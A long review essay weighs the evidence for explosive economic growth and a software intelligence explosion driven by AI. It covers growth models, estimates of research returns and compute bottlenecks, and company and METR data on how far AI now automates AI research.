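People who expect much faster growth usually start from the fact that an economy can double its factories through investment but cannot double its workforce the same way. AI could remove that difference. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which capital can replace labour so well that it in effect reproduces itself. In most of these models, growth speeds up and workers receive a smaller share of income.

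Tom Davidson developed this argument in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* If people can build AI workers and robots as they build other machines, doubling all of them doubles output with existing technology. Some of the extra workers do research, so technology also improves and output more than doubles. This restores Kremer's loop between population and ideas, with AI workers and robots taking the place of a growing human population.

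Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu tested the argument against nine objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They thought most of the objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, were unlikely to prevent explosive growth on their own. They also argued that a burst of rapid automation could raise growth for some years, even without lasting feedback. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. This conclusion is reasonable, though it depends almost entirely on how broadly AI can replace labour.

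In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI turned a similar argument into a simulation called GATE. In GATE, investors decide how much to spend on chips. More chips and better algorithms allow AI to do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more chips. GATE produces much faster growth than Jones and Tonetti's model, although both assume that tasks cannot easily replace one another. The difference comes mostly from how tasks become automated. In GATE this depends on the amount of computation available, which has been growing several-fold a year, whereas Jones and Tonetti rely on the record of machines since 1950. GATE's approach suits AI better, but nobody knows how much computation it would take to automate nursing, for example, or whether any amount would be enough without suitable robots.

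In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing more than 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by a few percent. Once the two are about equal, AI's contribution would soon far exceed the human one.

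To fit a century of progress into a decade, research has to go ten times as fast. Suppose so much research is duplicated that eight times the effort only doubles its speed. Going ten times as fast would then take a thousand times the effort made at the same stage of an ordinary century, and AI research effort growing 25-fold a year could supply that in a little over two years. So diminishing returns to the number of researchers are not a strong objection to the claim that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. A better objection is that a thousand times as many researchers would not have a thousand times as many laboratories, telescopes or patients for clinical trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments would slow progress, but they expect AI to get much more out of each one and eventually to build more equipment.

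*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, describes three stages in building the equipment. AI first directs human workers, who become more productive with constant expert instruction. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and robot factories. In the last stage, machines might assemble products from molecules, as living cells do. If robots and their factories doubled in number every year, industrial capacity would grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

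The second stage would remove the weak links that worry Jones and Tonetti, but only if robots did every essential step in making and running more robots, including mining and refining ore, making motors and chips, repairing one another and building power stations. If people still did one of these steps, the number of robots could grow no faster than people could expand that step. Even fully automated production would eventually run into limits on energy and waste heat, though these could allow an economy far larger than today's.

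### Returns to intelligence, and slow adoption

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes analyzing such bottlenecks in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence". The term refers to how much extra intelligence adds to output, just as economists ask how much an extra worker or acre adds. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, a brilliant biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. Amodei says slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, laws and physical limits can all make extra intelligence less useful.

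Amodei nonetheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, have driven much of that progress, and that talented people could have made many of them years earlier. He also thinks intelligence will find ways around many obstacles, for example by designing experiments that need fewer steps. This tenfold acceleration is still far less than one might expect from millions of geniuses who think many times faster than people. The essay is persuasive about the kinds of limits that matter but gives much less support for the tenfold figure.

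The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even this underestimates the friction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Invention can be rapid while the other two stages take decades. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned whole factories to give each machine its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because organisations must learn from experience what a system can safely do.

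Jones gives two supporting examples. Driverless cars completed a famous desert race in 2005, and more than 20 years later they are still spreading. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and faster reading makes the rest of it more valuable.

But the history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI that can do whole jobs. Factory owners had to work out the new layouts for themselves, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could help plan its own adoption. New companies could also start with AI workers and take customers from firms that were slow to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a new company still needs licences, insurance and customers' trust. That seems right for hospitals and airlines, but it is a weaker answer for software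 companies or for robot factories that sell mainly to other robot factories.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

Most of the economists and forecasters in this debate accept that production has bottlenecks, but they disagree, mainly about how long people will remain among them. The task model can show how much this matters. When machines are already very productive at their own tasks, automating more tasks raises output per worker because people can concentrate on the remaining ones. If workers can move freely and the shares of income going to labour and capital stay stable, output per worker grows at about 1/(1−σ) times the rate of automation, plus any improvement in the workers themselves.

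If σ is 0.3, the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent a year gives growth of about 2.4 percent. For 30 percent growth, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. If σ were 0.5, the required rate would still be about 12 percent. Within this range, the speed of automation matters more than the exact value of σ, even though σ gets most of the attention.

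The future rate may be higher than the past rate. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because those would be the most profitable tasks to automate. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent an intelligence explosion within one industry. Coey would add a separate stock of digital workers that investors could enlarge directly. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them, and nobody yet knows how much they would speed up growth.

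Robots are probably the main point of disagreement. Jones and Tonetti think that people will still be rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classrooms and calming confused patients at night for at least several decades. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at any such task that growth depends on, and expects world growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, hardly matters after 2030, because growth will be limited by things like energy rather than by human labour.

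The evidence for this timetable is thin. Bayesian Investor relies on experiments in which robots learned delicate handling, and on METR's finding that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks. But METR measures work done on computers, and extending the trend to physical work is an assumption. Even if the software were ready, companies would still have to manufacture hundreds of millions of robots and make them reliable enough to work unsupervised.

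Robots that fell somewhat short of automating every task could still cause very rapid growth for a time. Suppose they helped raise the automated share of tasks from 81 percent to 95 percent in 20 years. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, and displaced workers were as good at the remaining tasks as at their old ones, the ceiling on output would rise almost sevenfold, or by about 10 percent a year. No rich country has grown that fast for so long. If automation stopped there, growth would slow as output approached the new ceiling. It would then depend on how quickly people could improve at the last 5 percent of tasks.

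## Estimates of whether automated AI research would accelerate

AI research depends less on physical work than the economy as a whole does, so machines may be able to take over all of it much sooner. Whether the research would then accelerate depends largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Several groups have estimated r from the history of AI. Most of their central estimates are above 1, the threshold for acceleration, but most of their ranges extend below it.

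### Estimating r from past progress

The simplest method needs only two growth rates. Suppose efficiency and research input have both grown steadily for some years. In Jones's equation, that can happen only if the growing research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It follows that:

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects figures from earlier studies that can be used to calculate r. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, or 1.43 times a year. Since late 2022, the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.43 by 1.24 gives an r of about 1.15. The two figures cover different periods, which is a common problem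 in these calculations.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They put r between 1 and 4 and concluded that software progress could plausibly keep getting faster even if hardware stopped improving. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Both papers draw heavily on the same estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm each other. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that r was below 1 for computer chess.

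Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimated r for three areas of AI, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The table shows two of their areas beside the other estimates:

| Estimate | Area | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
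| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The range for their third area, reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, is 0.38 to 2.71. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to current AI, and its range lies entirely above 1. But Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area. This leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas spread into the area, as well as company staff who publish nothing. If those groups grew faster than the group of people who published, the true r is lower. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions behind the whole debate as "shakier than most people realize".

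A larger problem is that AI companies were buying far more compute during the years these estimates cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on it. If so, r would be lower in a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips stays fixed.

### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Hinton, Bengio and others, September 2026) turns these estimates into a timetable. It averages Ho and Whitfill's central values, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumes that AI systems do all the research.

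Each doubling of efficiency then speeds up progress by about 31 percent (2^0.39 ≈ 1.31), so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Nine more doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

The calculation is correct, but small changes in its inputs make a large difference. With the original values, a tenfold acceleration requires efficiency to rise about 370-fold. If β stays at 1.01 but r is 1.1 instead of 1.39, it requires an eight-billion-fold rise and takes about five years. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.5, because researchers often duplicate one another's work, it requires a 15-million-fold rise and takes nearly four years. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, and nobody knows how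 far away those are. An r only slightly above 1 might therefore never produce a tenfold acceleration.

The timetable is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace even though full automation would greatly enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, every day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI could in principle run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's.

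### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow the feedback: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes. Estimates of r mainly address the first. Chan and colleagues judge that the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, though it comes from limited data and simplified models. They have less evidence on the other three.

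They think data could hold back progress in some fields more than others. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can instead learn from whether their own attempts succeed. Much of AI research also allows this, because an agent can change some code and see whether a model trains faster. In biology, finding out whether an attempt succeeded may require a slow and expensive experiment.

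Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence about hard-to-automate tasks. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues showed in a 2026 model that rapid automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion even if some tasks remained bottlenecks, but nobody has measured which research tasks will resist automation or how much they would matter.

There is also no direct evidence on slow processes, of which training is probably the most important. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, can take three months or more. Improving a model after its main training is quicker, but Chan and colleagues don't know how far that can go. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting shorter. This is possible, but a company that needs half as much computation has to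 choose between finishing in half the time and training a better model in the same time.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers would have to share the compute available for experiments. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used changes in the relative price of researchers and compute at AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When they counted all research compute, σ was about 2.6, so extra researchers could readily make up for limited compute. When they counted only how many frontier-scale experiments a company could run, σ was about zero, which means that adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

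The two results differ because frontier models keep growing. Suppose a company's research compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does, while the computation in a frontier training run grows 4.5-fold. Each year the company can run about a quarter fewer full-size experiments, despite having more compute. Compute has become abundant if small experiments are good enough, but if researchers can learn what will work only from experiments near the size of the best models, it has become scarcer even though progress has continued.

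More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let companies train more advanced frontier models, and experiments have to become more advanced to keep up. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier training runs. They call the overall evidence on compute mixed because nobody has shown whether experiments' compute needs grow this way.

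Researchers can already use very small models to predict some results at large scale, which suggests that full-size experiments are not always necessary. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reached a related result by retraining older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale.

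This is the strongest evidence that progress would slow if companies stopped adding compute, but it is not conclusive. Companies that expect to have more chips every year have good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If they stopped getting more chips, their researchers might find other methods, although there is little evidence about how many remain to be found.

Research could also accelerate greatly before a bottleneck stopped further gains. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which σ is about 0.83. If compute and researchers are equally important, the formula for weak links gives a maximum speed-up of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 32-fold, from an unlimited supply of AI researchers. A year's progress would then take less than two weeks. With σ at 0.5, the maximum is twofold.

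A reader objected that the ratio of researchers to compute has already changed by several orders of magnitude without a shortage of either halting progress, although this kind of model would predict a halt. The post's author replied in the comments that the objection was "pretty compelling", but weaker if the number of near-frontier experiments is what matters. Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether it is.

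### Efficiency and capability

Using a single value of r also assumes that many weak researchers are equivalent to fewer strong ones. Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI scientist. He therefore divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute can do on those tasks.

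In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI systems to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether research accelerates.

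His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, which is the continuous growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year) divided by that of research staff (0.86 a year).

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needed people. With σ at 0.61, this gives capability a value of 3.45, far above the threshold.

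The high value for capability is based on very little data about long tasks. Only 15 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can last months. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work.

To allow for such uncertainty, he ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the six inputs:

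| | Baseline | Middle 95 percent of simulations | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| Both at once | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49 percent |

The 49 percent is the share of simulations that pass the threshold when the inputs vary over ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different percentage. For efficiency growth, he gives half the weight to an estimate based on the falling price of running AI models and divides the rest equally among three studies of training. The baseline value for efficiency would rise from 1.07 to 1.36 if he used the price estimate alone, and fall to about 0.1 if he used only the part of training progress that does not depend on scale.

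The percentage also counts any lasting acceleration as an explosion, however weak. If the lower value is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research input eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 percent, so a tenfold acceleration would take 47 doublings. In some of the 49 percent of simulations, progress would therefore accelerate too slowly to seem like an explosion to people living through it. A simulation that fails the test could still include a large temporary burst of progress.

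The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. Efficiency has the lower value in 80 percent of them, and knowing how fast efficiency actually grows would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the threshold is passed. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it doesn't address the bottleneck that accounts for the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two results. It also always leaves some tasks to people, which makes it unsuitable for studying full automation. In the model, an AI system with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue would count only as a more efficient worker on that task. Leaving out compute makes an explosion look more likely than it should, while the other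 two limitations probably make it look less likely.

### How strong the feedback is now

Most estimates of r describe what would happen after AI takes over all AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They break the loop into elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of three terms:

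return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to efficiency

If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates even if the number of people and chips stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their scale, the response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, so a one-point rise in the index takes about 17 percent more efficiency.

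They have almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the product to exceed 1. Each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of the threshold, which would have required nearly a twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

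The 9 percent is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster staff do not make experiments run faster. But the threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, which counts all stages of development, that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7 percent per point, below the observed 9. The finding that AI progress has not passed the threshold is therefore plausible, but a different efficiency estimate could reverse it. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

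Even if the feedback became self-sustaining, it might not last. If AI can improve only some of the necessary parts of a model's computation, the other parts limit further gains and progress slows again. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI progress could accelerate on tasks with answers that are easy to check, including many in AI research, but be slower on the broader range of work that matters to the economy.

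Cunningham and Shetty (2026) develop the idea of temporary gains in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares AI agents to robots that can pick only the apples below a certain height. If agents can make 60 percent of the possible improvements to an algorithm, even an unlimited number of them will leave the other 40 percent undone. One agent may do as much as a person does in a week, but a second adds little because it works on the same improvements. Each new generation of AI therefore brings a jump in progress, after which people have to do most of the remaining work until a more capable generation arrives.

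This model seems to describe AI agents in early 2026 better than one that counts them as additional human researchers, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion. If the improvements one generation can find are enough to make the next much more capable, the gains can keep getting larger. Whether they do depends on how many relatively easy improvements remain, which the historical value of r doesn't directly measure.

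### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of r differ partly because researchers measure research input differently. With Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth, counting the staff of leading AI companies gives an r of 1.07. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which have grown by only about 23 percent a year, would raise r to more than 4. Including spending on compute for experiments would lower it to 0.8. The choice of measure affects the estimate more than most of the statistical error that the studies report.

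Researchers also define efficiency differently. Most studies measure the efficiency of training a model, but the efficiency of running it determines how many automated researchers the available chips can support. Training became more efficient partly through methods that work only at large scale, so studies that exclude those gains find far slower progress. Research labour has never multiplied while compute stayed fixed, so no single historical growth rate can show what would happen if it did.

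AI companies have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how much compute they used to train models released since 2024, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public figures for spending on running agents for research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which could mean a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent.

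The most useful evidence would come from experiments. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, which would show directly how far labour and compute can replace each other. This would be expensive, though using AI agents as the extra labour would reduce the cost. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

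## Observations and trials of AI doing AI research

AI companies have begun to publish some of the information that these estimates lack. Anthropic and OpenAI report how much of their own research AI now does, and METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's unpublished data. Most of their findings concern the first of the five claims, that AI can take over AI research, and far fewer concern the second, that the feedback then accelerates.

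### The companies' own figures

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

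In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure for its AI research and development as a whole, which includes more than writing code. It said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from under 1 percent in February. The category covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that researchers can hand over the remaining work as easily as they handed over the first quarter, which is doubtful if they started with the easiest work.

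Anthropic also tests Claude on research tasks. In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In a more open-ended project, agents investigated whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

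To study judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the answers. It preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model as of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. The increase suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the test doesn't show that it is better than researchers' judgement, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

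OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and people still set its research priorities. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that agents needed human help in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

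OpenAI published an update in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with estimates of how often agents succeed without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Success also depends heavily on the kind of work:

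| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent |
| Answering technical questions | 72 percent |
| Launching training runs | 35 percent |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29 percent |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25 percent |

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. These are only a few recollections, but they are relevant to Klainerman's expectation that new ideas will keep coming from people.

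OpenAI also asked a question similar to the one that Cunningham and colleagues wanted companies to ask research managers. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), it asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its compute. If 60 percent of a team with agents does as much as the full team without agents, then agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). The trade is hypothetical, but it suggests a much smaller gain than the amount of code does.

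### METR's investigation of Anthropic

None of these figures directly measures how fast AI itself is improving. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two times and called a higher figure plausible. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, although Mowshowitz notes that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

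In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

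The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR suggested that the scores may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

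METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace, which is compatible with Anthropic's finding that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. METR also had data from newer models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but other inputs may have contributed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

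Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates of how much AI helps them. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. In a May 2026 review, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing.

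In a 2025 trial, METR researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers, according to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to their effect today, but the programmers' error about their own speed is still a good reason not to rely on polls.

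Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

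METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI research at a leading company. It is relevant to both the first and second claims, but it shows only that the pace rose, not that each increase will cause another. METR saw no major bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

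### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure for publicly available models is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A model may take far more or less time than the people did.

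By this measure, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, a year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed an hour and a half, and in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. The horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates the newer trend at about tenfold a year and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning, which companies have been expanding quickly, accounts for a sizable share of their compute spending.

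Estimates of the longest time horizons are very uncertain. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR has to see the model fail on enough tasks. The best models now complete many of METR's longest tasks, so a few successes or failures can move the estimate by many hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least" 16 hours.

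The time horizon also depends on the success rate required. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success but 27 minutes at 80 percent, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord pointed out that a model could reach an infinite horizon on routine computer work without being able to think creatively.

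Naam argues that the METR benchmark greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real research. He calculates that agents inside OpenAI can manage tasks of about 16 minutes with 80 percent success, and agents inside Google about nine minutes. At the same success rate, Mythos Preview managed four hours on the benchmark. Naam attributes the difference mainly to real work being messier than tasks a computer can grade.

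The difference at 50 percent success is easier to explain. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50 percent horizon was probably around two hours, about an eighth of the 16 hours or more that METR gave Mythos Preview. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist might finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times define the benchmark. That could account for much of the eightfold difference. The rising horizon still supports the first claim, but a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can do two days of a leading researcher's work.

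### Independent trials

In an earlier METR evaluation, 61 machine-learning experts made 71 attempts at seven open-ended research tasks under the same conditions as agents built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. The agents did better when both had two hours, but people scored higher than the best agent when both had eight hours, and people kept improving with more time.

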